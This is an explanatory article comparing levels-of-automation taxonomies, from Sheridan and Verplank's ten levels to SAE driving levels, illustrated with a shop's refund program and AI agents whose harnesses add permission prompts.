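# Levels of automation, from recommending to executing: the classic taxonomies and their limits for software agents

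## What is the difference between a machine that recommends and one that acts?

A level of automation is a rank on a scale of how much of a task a machine does and how much say a person keeps. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people and equipment work together, have used such scales since 1978. The best-known scale, set out that year, has ten ranks, from a machine that gives no help to one that acts without consulting anybody. Designers of undersea vehicles, cockpits and control rooms used the early scales. Researchers and companies now apply them to software agents that run on AI models and can read files, send messages and move money. Each well-known scale moves at some rank from machines that recommend an action to machines that carry it out.

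When a customer tells an online shop that a £40 lamp arrived cracked, a program that recommends might read the message, find the order and draft a £40 refund for a clerk to review and approve. A program that acts would also read the message, find the order and draft the refund, but would then send it to the payment system itself. The two programs could share all their code up to that step, and the customer could get the same apology from both.

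### Five acts in one refund

Most people would describe either version by saying that the computer gave the customer a refund. That sentence runs together five different acts.

| Act | What it consists of | Program that drafts | Program that issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposing | Putting forward one or more possible actions | The program | The program, perhaps with nobody looking |
| Choosing | Settling on one of them | The program, unless the clerk changes the draft | The program |
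| Authorising | Letting the chosen action go ahead | The clerk, one refund at a time | The shop's owner, in advance, by a standing rule |
| Executing | Carrying out the action so that something outside the machine's own output changes | The payment system, once the clerk presses the button | The payment system, once the program sends the instruction |
| Reporting | Telling a person what happened | The program, to a clerk who already knows most of it | The program, if anyone set it up to do so |

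Choosing and authorising are easy to confuse. If the clerk's screen shows a single amount above an "approve" button, the program has chosen, and the clerk decides only whether to approve its choice. The clerk chooses when the screen offers a refund, a replacement lamp or a voucher. In both cases, no money is paid until the clerk authorises it.

Authorisation can also come long before the action. The owner of the shop may have decided in January that the program can pay any refund under £50 without review. When it refunds the lamp in June, nobody has looked at the lamp, but the owner has already authorised the payment. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), a US National Research Council workshop report, describes a computer that acts on new information with "only blanket authorization and adjustment from the supervisor". A machine that acts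 can therefore still be under human authority, even though no person reviews the individual refund.

Two arrangements for authorising a machine's actions are management by consent, in which the machine acts only after a person approves, and management by exception, in which it acts unless a person stops it. The person can refuse an action under both, but the arrangements differ in what happens when the person doesn't respond. Suppose a clerk is at lunch when a refund needs authorising. Under management by consent, the refund waits in the queue, while under management by exception, the program announces that it will send the refund at two o'clock and does so unless the clerk stops it.

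Executing does not require proposing, either. A card terminal executes payments but never proposes one. This suggests that the five acts may not fit neatly on a single scale where each level adds something to the one below.

Reporting gets the least attention of the five, perhaps because the money has already moved by then, but people need it to correct mistakes. In *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, a chapter on remotely operated machines in space, Sheridan describes a human supervisor who sends goals, constraints, plans and orders, and receives reports of accomplishments and difficulties, with raw sensor data on request. The raw data matters because a report is also machine output and can be wrong. For example, a "refund issued" notice is weaker evidence of a refund than the shop's bank statement.

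### Dividing the work

According to Bainbridge (1983), the classic aim of automation is to replace human manual control, planning and problem solving with automatic devices and computers. Because this includes planning and problem solving, the program that only drafts refunds is automation too, even though it does not issue them. Bainbridge warns that automating an industrial process can enlarge the human operator's problems, because the classic approach leaves the operator responsible for whatever is abnormal. In the shop, the clerk would have to handle the cases that the program could not settle.

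Function allocation means deciding which parts of a task go to people and which to machines. Research on it goes back to ten American psychologists who were planning future air traffic control. Their report, *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951), contains what engineers still call the Fitts list, which gives six things that people did better than the machines of the day and five that machines did better. People were better at detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing large amounts of information for years and recalling the relevant part, reasoning inductively, and exercising judgement. Machines were better at responding quickly with smooth and precise force, doing repetitive work, holding information briefly and erasing it completely, reasoning deductively (computation included),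 and doing many things at once.

The psychologists added to their 1951 list a caution that nobody could foresee what machines might later do. The refund program supports that caution, because it can read an angry, misspelled complaint and work out that it concerns a cracked lamp. This requires perceiving patterns, which the list assigned to humans.

Taken literally, the list implies that a designer should give each function to whichever party performs it better. That rule does not settle who should have authority. A program may write more accurate refunds than the clerk does, but the shop's owner may still want a person to authorise them, because someone has to answer for the money. Fitts and colleagues came closer to the question of authority when they discussed how to divide work between pilots and ground controllers. They held that, other things being equal, the best-informed person should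 decide, and should do so near where the information arises. Pilots know about fuel and icing, while controllers know about traffic over a wide area. By that principle, a clerk is badly placed to authorise a refund after seeing only the finished draft, and well placed after taking the customer's telephone call.

The same report sketched four possible futures for the human operator: no role at all in a fully automatic system, monitoring an automatic system, performing the critical functions while machinery does the rest, and keeping primary control with better data and displays. The group offered these only to illustrate the range, but they form a rough order by how much the person does, a generation before anyone numbered such levels.

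### Supervising a machine that acts

When a person hands execution to a machine, their job usually changes but doesn't disappear. In supervisory control, a person sets goals, watches a machine carry them out and steps in when needed. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, helped develop the idea in the 1960s for remote manipulators. An operator on Earth who steers a distant arm by hand has to wait to see each movement on the screen before making the next. This delay causes far less trouble if the arm can finish a short task by itself.

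The name comes from an analogy with office life. A supervisor gives general directions, staff turn them into detailed actions, and staff then boil the results down into a summary. Sheridan and Hennessy divide the supervisor's work into five jobs, which carry over to the shop without much strain:

- **Planning** is deciding what the computer should handle and when to shut it down. The owner settles on refunds under £50.
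- **Instructing** is putting the plan into the computer, here as a spending limit and a returns policy.
- **Monitoring** is watching normal operation and making small adjustments, such as lowering the limit before Christmas.
- **Intervening** is breaking into the automatic process to stop one task, start another or deal with an emergency.
- **Learning** is drawing on experience to plan better next time.

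The supervisor's jobs run at different speeds. Monitoring and adjusting form a quick inner loop. Intervening leads back to new instructions after a longer interval, and what the supervisor learns takes the longest to reach the next plan. A version of the list from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) has six jobs, adding diagnosing problems between monitoring and intervening. The addition is sensible because a clerk who knows only that refunds have doubled does not yet know what to stop.

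*Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control* (Sheridan, 1984) describes a decision aid as a computer or a second person that advises the operator by answering questions. The operator still sends commands to the process and receives measurements of its state. The aid sees a subset of those commands, and its measurements may overlap only partly with the operator's, so each can know something the other does not.

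In supervisory control, a computer sits between the operator and the process. The operator gives the computer broad commands and receives summaries, while the computer runs its own feedback loop, measuring, acting, and measuring again, as a thermostat does. Sheridan compares a decision aid to a research staff and a controlling computer to a command staff. By his definition, the early programs that advised on medical diagnosis were not supervisory control systems. But one computer can do both jobs, and Sheridan and Hennessy note that a supervisor who sees everything through that computer may be unable to tell how independently it is acting.

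Stepping in also takes knowledge that a bystander may lack. Fitts and colleagues argued that controllers who monitor an automatic system need an adequate picture of the traffic at that moment and for a short time before it to take over in an emergency. Human factors researchers now call this situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. For the clerk, it might mean seeing that one customer has claimed four cracked lamps this month, suspecting fraud, and expecting a fifth claim.

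A related hazard is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without enough checking. It leads to errors of commission, as when a clerk approves a £400 refund on a £40 lamp because the draft gave that amount, and errors of omission, as when a clerk misses a duplicate claim because the program did not flag it. In Sheridan and Hennessy's view, operators act on how trustworthy the system seems, which may differ from how trustworthy it is. Experiments are needed to show how often people make such errors, and whether they make more of them when a machine advises or when it acts.

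### Agents, tool calls and permission prompts

An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model and software tools to pursue a goal over several steps. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, count a system as an agent only if it runs in a loop of planning how to make progress, acting with the tools available and observing the outcome.

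When such a system receives the lamp complaint, the model first requests the order record and the returns policy, and receives both. It then requests a £40 refund to the customer's card, but the payment system returns an error because the card has expired. The model requests store credit instead, a step that nobody wrote into a script. Each of these requests to a piece of software is a tool call. Looking up the order changes nothing in the shop's records or bank account, but issuing the credit does, so only some tool calls count as execution in the sense of the table above.

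The model itself only produces output, mostly text. Reid and colleagues call the surrounding software a "harness"; it turns the output into actions and feeds the results back to the model. The harness can also include approval checkpoints. The narrowest kind is a permission prompt, a request for a person to approve one tool call before it runs. This applies management by consent to a single step.

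For an agent, the harness determines whether the model's output is a recommendation or an action. If the payment tool has a permission prompt, the model's request for £40 of credit is a recommendation until the clerk approves it. Without the prompt, the same request moves the money. An engineer can switch between the two by changing a setting, without changing the model.

### Stopping a mistake

Suppose the program misplaces a decimal point and arrives at £400. In the drafting version, the mistake has to get past the clerk before it costs the shop anything. The clerk can catch it by reading the draft and correct it in a few seconds. This protection depends on how carefully the clerk reads, and a clerk who approves drafts by reflex provides none.

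Waiting for a person to read a recommendation also has drawbacks. A customer whose refund sits in a queue over a long weekend is worse off, and in some systems the delay would be unacceptable. In the nuclear plants that Sheridan and Hennessy describe, electronics trigger the main emergency safeguards in extreme conditions, and the human supervisor takes the follow-up actions.

When the program issues refunds itself, the shop has to prevent a bad payment, notice it or undo it. Prevention requires a limit that holds whatever the program requests. For example, the payment system could reject any refund larger than the original price. Fitts and colleagues wanted air traffic control equipment that would similarly make it impossible for anyone to assign two aircraft to the same block of space. They meant the equipment to limit what people could do, but such limits work as well on machines.

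Noticing a mistake depends on reports and on someone reading them. A mistaken refund may go unreported, since a customer who receives £400 for a £40 lamp has little reason to write in. Undoing a mistake depends on reversibility, meaning whether anyone can reverse the action's effects and how much effort or loss that would involve. The shop can ask for its £360 back and may get it, after some emails and perhaps the loss of a customer. If the program also sent that customer's address to a stranger, the shop can't undo the disclosure, because it has no way to make the stranger forget the address.

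## How did the first ten-level scale rank advice and action?

The ten-level scale comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of how people could remotely control underwater vehicles to search for, recover and handle objects. A teleoperator is a remotely controlled vehicle or arm, with sensors and motors, that lets a person work in a place too distant or dangerous to enter. The scale takes up three pages of the 188-page report, which covers subjects from propulsion to programming languages.

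### The problem under water

By the late 1970s, divers were reaching their depth limits, and going deeper risked lives and required expensive support. A crewed submersible could protect its occupants, but the pressure vessel and life support made it far more expensive than the same vehicle without a crew. An uncrewed vehicle avoided the danger and the extra cost, but its operator had to see and handle everything through a link that added delay and noise, using cameras that showed little in murky water and mechanical hands that were slower and clumsier than human ones.

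Engineers could build fixed automation for undersea jobs that never changed, but many jobs were different each time. A fully independent robot might have coped with these and would have made the poor link matter much less. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, quote Sheridan and Verplank's admission that they had neither such devices nor the understanding to build them. Sheridan and Verplank therefore suggested supervisory control and levels of automation as ways to get some of the benefits of an independent machine without having one. They also expected better computers to increase the need for good interaction between people and machines, because people would take on new functions as they gave up old ones.

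T. L. Brooks, a thesis student in the same laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was developing an arm-control system called SUPERMAN, which illustrates what a computer of the time could do. To program it to take a nut off a bolt, the operator placed the arm on the nut and pressed a button to record the position, then entered commands to grip the nut, turn it by 180 degrees and pull. If the arm met more than a set amount of resistance, the nut was still on the bolt, so the program let go, returned to the start and turned it again. Otherwise the nut was free and the program ended. The operator could run the saved program by pressing one button, and interrupt it with a stop button or by pulling on a control stick.

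SUPERMAN executed the job without help, but it never proposed removing the nut or chose how to do it, so it was automatic in one respect and manual in the others. Sheridan later wrote in *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that he and Verplank proposed their levels to counter a popular notion that a system was either automated or not.

### The table of 1978 and the list of 2000

Writers usually cite a much shorter list. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens printed it in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000) as part of a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. The 1978 column in the table below follows the paraphrase in *Key Issues in Human Systems Integration* (2020), a set of workshop slides from The Aerospace Corporation.

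| Level | 1978 table, in paraphrase | Short list of 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person performs the entire task | The computer gives no help, and the person makes every decision and takes every action |
| 2 | The computer helps by providing options | The computer offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | The computer provides options and suggests one | The computer narrows the options to a few |
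| 4 | The computer selects an action, and the person chooses whether to perform it | The computer suggests one option |
| 5 | The computer selects an action and performs it if the person approves | The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | The computer selects an action and performs it unless the person stops it in time | The computer gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
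| 7 | The computer acts, then informs the person | The computer acts, then has to inform the person |
| 8 | The computer acts and informs the person on request | The computer acts and informs the person only on request |
| 9 | The computer acts and decides what information to give the person | The computer acts and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | The computer acts and decides what information to give, and whether to give any | The computer decides everything and ignores the person |

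A single recommendation first appears at level 3 in the 1978 table and at level 4 on the short list. Suppose the refund program lists a refund, a replacement lamp and a voucher, with a star beside the refund. That matches level 3 of the 1978 table, where the computer provides options and suggests one. On the short list, it falls between level 3, a reduced set of options, and level 4, a single suggestion.

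Level 6 changed too. In Sheridan and Verplank's description, the computer informs the person "in plenty of time to stop it", but on the short list the person has only a restricted time to object. A refund program that gave the clerk four seconds to object would satisfy the newer wording but hardly the older one.

Other versions of the scale number the levels differently. PetroWiki's *Levels of automation*, an entry in a reference wiki for petroleum engineers, has a revised scale of eight levels, and at level 8 the computer does everything autonomously. At level 8 of the ten-level scale, the computer still has to tell a person what it did if asked. Anyone who describes a product as "level 8" therefore needs to say which scale they mean.

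The short list also left out much of the 1978 table. According to Johnson and colleagues, the original had three columns, for the interaction, the human's functions and the computer's functions. Arrows between the human and computer columns showed how one function led to another. In their example, adapted from level 6, the person requests options and the computer gets them, the person requests a selection and the computer makes one, and the computer starts the action once the person approves. On the short list, every entry begins with what the computer does, and the person's part appears mostly as a condition.

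In the columns, only the person could request options and only the computer could report. Johnson and colleagues infer that Sheridan and Verplank assumed a human supervisor who starts the activity and monitors it, which is hard to see in the short list. This assumption fits an operator who sends a vehicle to a bolt on the seabed, but it fits the refund program less well because a customer's message starts the process and the clerk may not know about it yet.

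Johnson and colleagues also noticed that the table had no function for stopping the computer, even though level 6 depends on the person being able to stop it. An engineer who built only the listed functions would leave out the control that separates level 6 from level 7.

### Does the machine already execute at level 1?

Accounts of the bottom level differ. The Aerospace Corporation describes level 1 as no automation. Johnson and colleagues similarly describe the person getting the options, selecting an action and starting it. In PetroWiki's version, the person does the whole task "except for actual operation by machine", so the machine carries out what the person has decided.

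PetroWiki is the weakest of these sources, since it is a wiki and its scale is a revision. Still, its wording makes sense for teleoperators. An operator on a ship cannot turn a nut on the seabed by hand, so a machine must turn it even if the person makes every decision. The accounts may also be compatible, because a person can start an action that a machine then carries out, as when the SUPERMAN operator pressed a button and the machine performed the job.

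The disagreement affects where SUPERMAN belongs. PetroWiki's reading puts its nut program at level 1, which means machines execute actions even at the bottom of the scale. The short list has no level for a machine that executes exactly what a person chose, as the nut program and a card terminal do. On that list, the person takes every action at level 1, and the computer acts on its own selection from level 5 up.

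### Finding the line

On the short list, the computer proposes a full set of options at level 2, a few at level 3 and one at level 4, and the person decides what to do and carries it out. At level 5 the computer executes the action if the person approves, which is called management by consent. At level 6 it executes unless the person vetoes the action, which is called management by exception. From level 7 upwards it executes without first giving the person a chance to intervene, and the levels differ mainly in what the person learns afterwards.

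A designer can draw the line between recommending and executing in either of two places, depending on what they want to protect. The computer becomes able to carry out the action between levels 4 and 5, and to do so without a person's agreement to that particular action between levels 5 and 6. A shop owner who does not want the refund program connected to the payment system should stop at level 4. If the owner only wants a clerk to agree to every payment, level 5 is enough.

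### Three variables in one ranking

The scale tracks three different things in turn. From level 2 to level 4, the number rises as the computer leaves the person fewer options. At levels 5 and 6, it rises as authorisation weakens from requiring the person's approval to giving the person a limited time to veto. From level 7, the person no longer authorises individual actions, and the number rises as they lose control over notification (what the computer reports and when). Level 10 of the short list goes further, because a computer that "decides everything" presumably also decides whether to act at all.

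In a related criticism, Johnson and colleagues argue that the original table mixes reasoning, decisions and actions. They argue that it also mixes work on the task itself with the teamwork of requesting, approving and telling.

A single number cannot stand for options, authorisation and notification, because the three do not always rise together. Johnson and colleagues' example combines the authorisation of level 6 with the notification of level 8, so the computer gives the person time to stop it, acts, and afterwards reports only if asked. They consider this consistent with the original table, which had a footnote indicating that other variations were possible. Similarly, a program that shows the clerk three remedies and pays out whichever one the clerk clicks has the options of level 3 and the execution of level 5.

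The scale leaves out many combinations of advice and reporting. The computer might offer no options, all of them, a few or one, and it might report always, on request, at its own discretion or never. By a rough count, that makes sixteen combinations even when a clerk has to approve every payment, and the scale has one level for all of them.

The levels therefore have an order, but they do not measure an amount. Going from level 4 to level 5 lets the refund program move money. Going from level 8 to level 9 changes who decides whether the owner receives a report. The sizes of these two steps cannot be compared because they have no common unit. For the same reason, level 8 is not twice as automated as level 4, and a shop that processes half its refunds at each of those levels does not average level 6.

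Even the order of the levels is open to dispute. Johnson and colleagues ask whether a machine that only gathers options has a low level of autonomy if it can filter them and the person has no other way to learn what they are. If the refund program at level 3 leaves the replacement lamp off its list of remedies, it may influence a new clerk more than a level 4 program influences an experienced clerk who knows every remedy in the returns policy. Near the top of the scale, an owner who gets a level 9 program's reports on all unusual payments may know more than an owner who could question a level 8 program but never does.

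The order is sounder from level 4 to level 7, where each step makes it easier for a payment to go out without a person's involvement. A rough order was also enough to show that automation is not all or nothing. Critics wanted guidance on using the levels in design. In *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan replies that the 1978 report was never meant to provide it.

### The lamp refund at levels 4 to 7

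At any of these four levels, the refund program can use the same model, read the same complaint and arrive at the same £40.

At **level 4**, the program displays "refund £40" but has no connection to the payment system. The clerk opens that system and types in that amount or a different one, or does nothing.

At **level 5**, the same message appears above an "approve" button. When the clerk presses it, the program sends the instruction to pay. The drafting program described earlier, with its approve button, belongs here if "the computer" includes the payment system, but it looks more like level 4 if "the computer" means only the program that writes the draft. The level isn't very meaningful until the shop specifies which software it is ranking.

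At **level 6**, the program notifies the clerk of the £40 payment and makes it at two o'clock unless the clerk presses "stop" first.

At **level 7**, the program pays the refund at once under the owner's standing rule for refunds below £50, and must then notify the clerk.

The four levels give the shop different protection against the mistaken £400 refund described earlier. At level 4 the clerk has to type the wrong figure to make the payment, which gives the clerk a reason to look at it. At level 5 one careless click sends the payment. At level 6 the shop loses the money if the clerk does nothing. At level 7 the clerk learns of the mistake only after the money has gone, unless the payment system enforces the £50 limit and rejects the instruction.

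The program is equally capable in all four cases. Johnson and colleagues distinguish two meanings of autonomy: self-sufficiency, or how well a machine operates without outside help, and self-directedness, or how free it is from outside control. Between levels 4 and 7, the shop changes what the program may do with its answer but not how well it finds that answer, so a high level isn't evidence that a program is good at refunds.

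A single shop may also use several levels at once. The owner could let the program pay refunds under £50 at level 7 and require approval for larger ones at level 5. The level then describes how the program handles a particular payment rather than the program as a whole.

Sheridan and Verplank similarly limited their scale to a single decision step. Johnson and colleagues give the table's full title as "Levels of automation in man-computer decision making for a single elemental decisive step", and complain that later researchers applied the levels to all the activity of complex systems. Even the lamp refund takes more than one such step. Before any payment, the program has to decide which order the customer means, whether the damage qualifies under the returns policy and which remedy to offer. A clerk who approves the payment at level 5 may never learn that the program matched the complaint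 to the wrong order, because it completed that step without showing anyone.

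## What did later taxonomies change?

Sheridan and Verplank's scale gives one number to one decision step. Later researchers wanted to describe whole jobs, in which a machine might do one part and a person another, so they divided up the work before ranking it. Mica Endsley and David Kaber divided the work into four functions but kept a single list of ten levels. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided it into four stages and gave each stage its own level. SAE International, an engineering body that writes standards for vehicles, ranked driving systems by the duties they leave to a person. The line between recommending and executing falls in a different place in each scheme, and SAE's levels barely distinguish the two.

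### Four functions and ten levels

Endsley and Kaber were trying to solve the out-of-the-loop problem, in which people whom automation has removed from direct control tend to perform badly when they have to step in. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) gives the example of a Northwest Airlines MD-80 that crashed at Detroit in 1987, killing all but one of the people on board. The crew had not set the wing flaps and slats correctly for take-off, and the automatic warning they relied on to catch that mistake failed.

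Kaber and Endsley count three jobs as out of the loop: supervising a computer, watching for a critical event, and accepting or rejecting what another controller does. The clerk with the "approve" button does the third job. The clerk can refuse any refund but is still out of the loop by this definition, because reading a finished draft doesn't involve planning or choosing anything.

They blame a common way of designing automation, in which engineers give the computer everything it can do and leave people the remainder, often to save on staff. Their alternative was to look for intermediate levels that kept a person at work on part of the task. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, present a taxonomy of such levels for a wide range of physical and mental tasks. It has four functions:

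- **Monitoring** is scanning displays to see what state the system is in.
- **Generating** is working out options or strategies for reaching a goal.
- **Selecting** is deciding on one of them.
- **Implementing** is carrying it out.

A person, a computer or both can perform each function. The ten levels are ten ways of assigning them.

| Level | Monitoring | Generating | Selecting | Implementing | What it amounts to |
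|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual Control | Person | Person | Person | Person | The person does everything |
| 2. Action Support | Both | Person | Person | Both | The computer helps to carry out what the person decided |
| 3. Batch Processing | Both | Person | Person | Computer | The person decides, and the computer carries it out |
| 4. Shared Control | Both | Both | Person | Both | Both suggest options and both carry out the person's choice |
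| 5. Decision Support | Both | Both | Person | Computer | Both suggest options, and the computer carries out the person's choice |
| 6. Blended Decision Making | Both | Both | Both | Computer | The computer acts on its own choice if the person consents, or on the person's choice |
| 7. Rigid System | Both | Computer | Person | Computer | The person has to choose from the computer's options |
| 8. Automated Decision Making | Both | Both | Computer | Computer | The person can suggest options, but the computer chooses |
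| 9. Supervisory Control | Both | Computer | Computer | Computer | The computer does the task while the person watches and can step in |
| 10. Full Automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer | The person has no part |

On the 1978 scale, the computer starts giving advice at a lower level than it starts acting. On the later scale, it helps carry out the action at level 2 and takes over the action at level 3, Batch Processing, but doesn't offer options until level 4. Batch Processing fills a gap in the short list from 2000 because it covers both SUPERMAN's nut program and the card terminal.

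The taxonomy has its own gap, however, because no level describes a machine that only gives advice. At every level where the computer helps to generate options, it also carries out at least part of the action. No level fits a refund program that displays "refund £40" and leaves the clerk to type the payment, because the computer generates the option and the clerk alone implements it. This is probably because Endsley and Kaber wrote for manufacturing, teleoperation, air traffic control and piloting, and in most of those a machine already stands between the person and the process.

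Authorisation is also hard to find in the table. Kaber and Endsley summarise the 1978 scale as assigning five verbs to the person or the computer: "gets", "selects", "starts", "approves" and "tells". In the table, generating, selecting and implementing roughly replace the first three, but nothing replaces "approves" or "tells". Management by consent therefore appears only as shared selection, at Blended Decision Making, and management by exception appears as the person's chance to step in at Supervisory Control. An owner could not learn from a program's level whether it would report a payment afterwards.

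The order of the levels is open to question too. Three possible performers for each of four functions give 81 combinations, of which Endsley and Kaber use ten. If every step up the list passed some work from the person to the computer and none the other way, the order would be beyond dispute. Three steps fail that test:

- From level 3 to level 4, the computer gains a part in generating options but has to share the implementing.
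- From level 6 to level 7, it takes over generating but gives up its part in selecting.
- From level 7 to level 8, it takes over selecting but has to share the generating again.

Ranking these pairs requires judging which function matters more. A shop owner could reasonably say that Rigid System, where a clerk makes the final choice from a fixed menu, is less automated than Blended Decision Making, where the clerk may only be consenting to the program's choice, but the taxonomy ranks Rigid System as more automated. Monitoring doesn't help settle the order, because the person and the computer share it at eight of the ten levels.

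Endsley and Kaber tested all ten levels of their taxonomy on thirty people in a simulated control task, which gave at least some evidence of how people perform at each level.

### Four levels in place of one

Parasuraman and colleagues avoid the ranking problem by not combining the functions. They distinguish four stages of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. Each stage has its own level, from fully manual to fully automatic, so a system has a profile of four levels. Unlike Endsley and Kaber, they split the work before a decision into two stages and treat generating and selecting options as one.

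The profiles below show how the level of automation at each stage differs among four familiar kinds of system. The ratings are approximate, and "none" means a person does all the work at that stage.

| System | Acquiring information | Analysing information | Selecting a decision | Carrying out the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather display in a cockpit | High: the radar scans the sky by itself | Low: the display colours rain by intensity | None: the pilot decides whether to turn | None |
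| Diagnostic aid in a hospital | Low: a nurse types in symptoms and test results | High: the program ranks the likely diseases | None: the doctor chooses the treatment | None |
| Collision-avoidance adviser in an airliner | High: the equipment tracks nearby aircraft | High: it predicts which of them will come too close | Fairly high: it gives one instruction, such as "climb" | None: the pilot flies the manoeuvre |
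| Automatic braking in a car | High: sensors track the road ahead | High: the computer predicts a collision | High: it decides to brake without asking | High: it applies the brakes |

A single number would hide most of this. *The General Automation Level Allocation (GALA) Framework*, a conference paper on classifying automation, illustrates the difficulty with a technology that highly automates decisions but barely automates action. The collision-avoidance adviser is such a system. It completes nearly all the analysis and decision-making before the pilot hears "climb", but it cannot move the aircraft.

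In these profiles, the boundary between recommending and executing falls between the last two columns. The adviser and the braking system have similar entries in every column but the last. If an aircraft maker let the autopilot fly the manoeuvre, only the last entry in the adviser's row would change. The two versions of the refund program differ in the same way.

The boundary between decision and action is less clear when a designer assigns a level to each. The ten-level list mainly suits the decision stage, but from level 5 upwards it describes a computer that carries out its own decision. Rating the braking system 7 for decisions therefore already implies that it acts. The action level then has to measure how much of the execution the machine does. A program that prints a cheque for a clerk to post does less of it than one that transfers the money, even if both chose the amount in the same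 way.

This model has no separate stage for authorisation either. Authorisation falls between the decision and the action, and the designer can specify it only by borrowing levels 5 and 6 from the old list. A usable description of the refund program would give the four levels and state separately who must approve the payment.

The boundary between acquiring and analysing information can also be hard to draw. Leaving light rain off a radar display is arguably analysis, because it depends on a judgement that light rain doesn't matter, but the pilot sees only a simpler picture. The GALA paper similarly criticises the frameworks it reviews because some of their distinctions, such as the one between sensation and perception, take specialist knowledge to apply, and even experts may disagree about them.

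### Choosing a level for each stage

To apply the model of Parasuraman and colleagues, a designer identifies the stages where automation might help and picks a provisional level for each. The designer then considers how those levels would affect the people using the system and revises them. After that, the designer considers the machine's reliability and the consequences of its mistakes, revises the levels again, and repeats both checks until neither calls for a change.

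Parasuraman's *Designing automation for human use* (2000) lists four primary criteria, all of them effects on people: mental workload, situation awareness, complacency (checking a machine too little because it is usually right) and loss of skill. The secondary criteria include reliability, the risks of decisions and actions, and how easily the automation fits with other systems.

Suppose a hospital wants its diagnostic aid to order blood tests and prescribe antibiotics as well. A designer following the procedure would begin with the staff:

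- **Workload:** automatic orders would save doctors time, unless they had to check every one.
- **Situation awareness:** a doctor who no longer reads the test results may not notice that a patient is getting worse.
- **Complacency:** after two hundred sound prescriptions, few doctors would look hard at the next one.
- **Skill loss:** junior doctors who never choose an antibiotic may be unable to do so on the day the program stops working.

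On these grounds the designer might have the program suggest two or three antibiotics instead of prescribing one. The secondary criteria could then further separate ordering tests from prescribing antibiotics. An unnecessary blood test costs a little money and leaves a bruise, while the wrong antibiotic can kill a patient who is allergic to it, so the same error rate could be acceptable for tests but not for antibiotics. After another round, the program might order routine tests by itself but only recommend antibiotics, for reasons that have little to do with how capable it is.

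Two designers could follow the same steps and reach different answers. Parasuraman and colleagues accept this, and state that their model does not prescribe what should be automated in a particular system. They also call it "an objective basis" for making that choice. The two claims are compatible only if "objective" is read narrowly, as describing the measurements that inform the choice. Experimenters can measure workload or situation awareness, but the model gives no way to weigh one against the other, so a hospital can't use it to decide how much loss of skill to accept for each hour saved. In *Designing automation for human use*, Parasuraman reviews mathematical and computational models of how people interact with automation, and calls combining them with this qualitative approach an important task for later research.

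The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was more willing to set rules. *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the FAA's human factors design standard, cites the four-stage article and has separate sections on information automation, decision aids and control automation. It states that automated systems "shall prevent the removal of the user from the command role". It also warns that reducing workload does not always help, because an autopilot relieves the pilot in cruise, when there is already little to do.

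Under FAA guidance, a user should be able to overrule the automation unless a person would not have enough time to decide. This exception would cover automatic braking in the last second before a crash, but it would be hard to apply to a hospital prescription or a refund.

### Who drives, who watches and who takes over

SAE International first issued its driving levels in 2014, in a document called J3016. The current edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), covers the dynamic driving task, which means everything a driver does from moment to moment in traffic: steering, controlling speed, watching the road, responding to what happens and planning manoeuvres. The task doesn't include choosing the destination, so a person can still decide where the car goes even at the highest level.

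The levels depend on who does this work, who takes over if something fails, and what conditions the manufacturer designed the system for. These conditions, which SAE calls the operational design domain, might be motorways in dry weather or the streets of one city below a certain speed.

| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road and responds | Who takes over on failure | Conditions |
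|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1. Driver assistance | Driver and system: the system does one of the two | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2. Partial automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3. Conditional automation | System | System | A person who must be ready when the system asks | Limited |
| 4. High automation | System | System | System | Limited |
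| 5. Full automation | System | System | System | Anywhere a human driver could reasonably drive |

Recommending has almost no place in the SAE levels of driving automation. A car that only advises the driver, through a lane-departure warning or a navigation program, is at Level 0. Every system from Level 1 upwards executes. The boundary between recommending and executing, which interested most earlier authors, therefore lies at the very bottom of the scale, and the five levels above it distinguish among systems that act.

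SAE's levels and the four-stage model treat automatic emergency braking very differently. It rates high at all four stages, but a car with no other automation is at Level 0. SAE's levels apply only to systems that do part or all of the driving on a sustained basis, and emergency braking intervenes only for a moment. SAE International's 2016 edition says that systems outside that definition "are not considered to be driving automation". A car at any level may have such features, and from Level 3 upwards avoiding crashes is part of the driving system's job.

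From Level 2 to Level 3, the task of watching the road moves from the driver to the system. A Level 2 system may steer and control speed for an hour without help, but the driver is still responsible for noticing a stopped lorry. City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability* (2026) reports a crash in Jiangxi Province in October 2025 in which the driver failed to do this. A Changan car in an assistance mode did not detect a broken-down semi-trailer in its lane and ran into it, killing a family of three. The driver had taken both hands off the wheel for about 13 seconds, and investigators named the driver's over-reliance and distraction as the main causes.

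The next step, from Level 3 to Level 4, changes who deals with failure. At Level 3, somebody has to stay awake and able to drive because the system can prompt them to take over. A Level 4 system has to reach a safe state itself, for example by pulling over and stopping, even if nobody responds.

A level applies to a feature, not the whole car, so one car may have a Level 1 feature for country roads and a Level 3 feature for motorway queues. As on the ten-level scale, a high level does not prove skill. A Level 4 shuttle that drives slowly around a campus may drive much worse than a Level 2 car.

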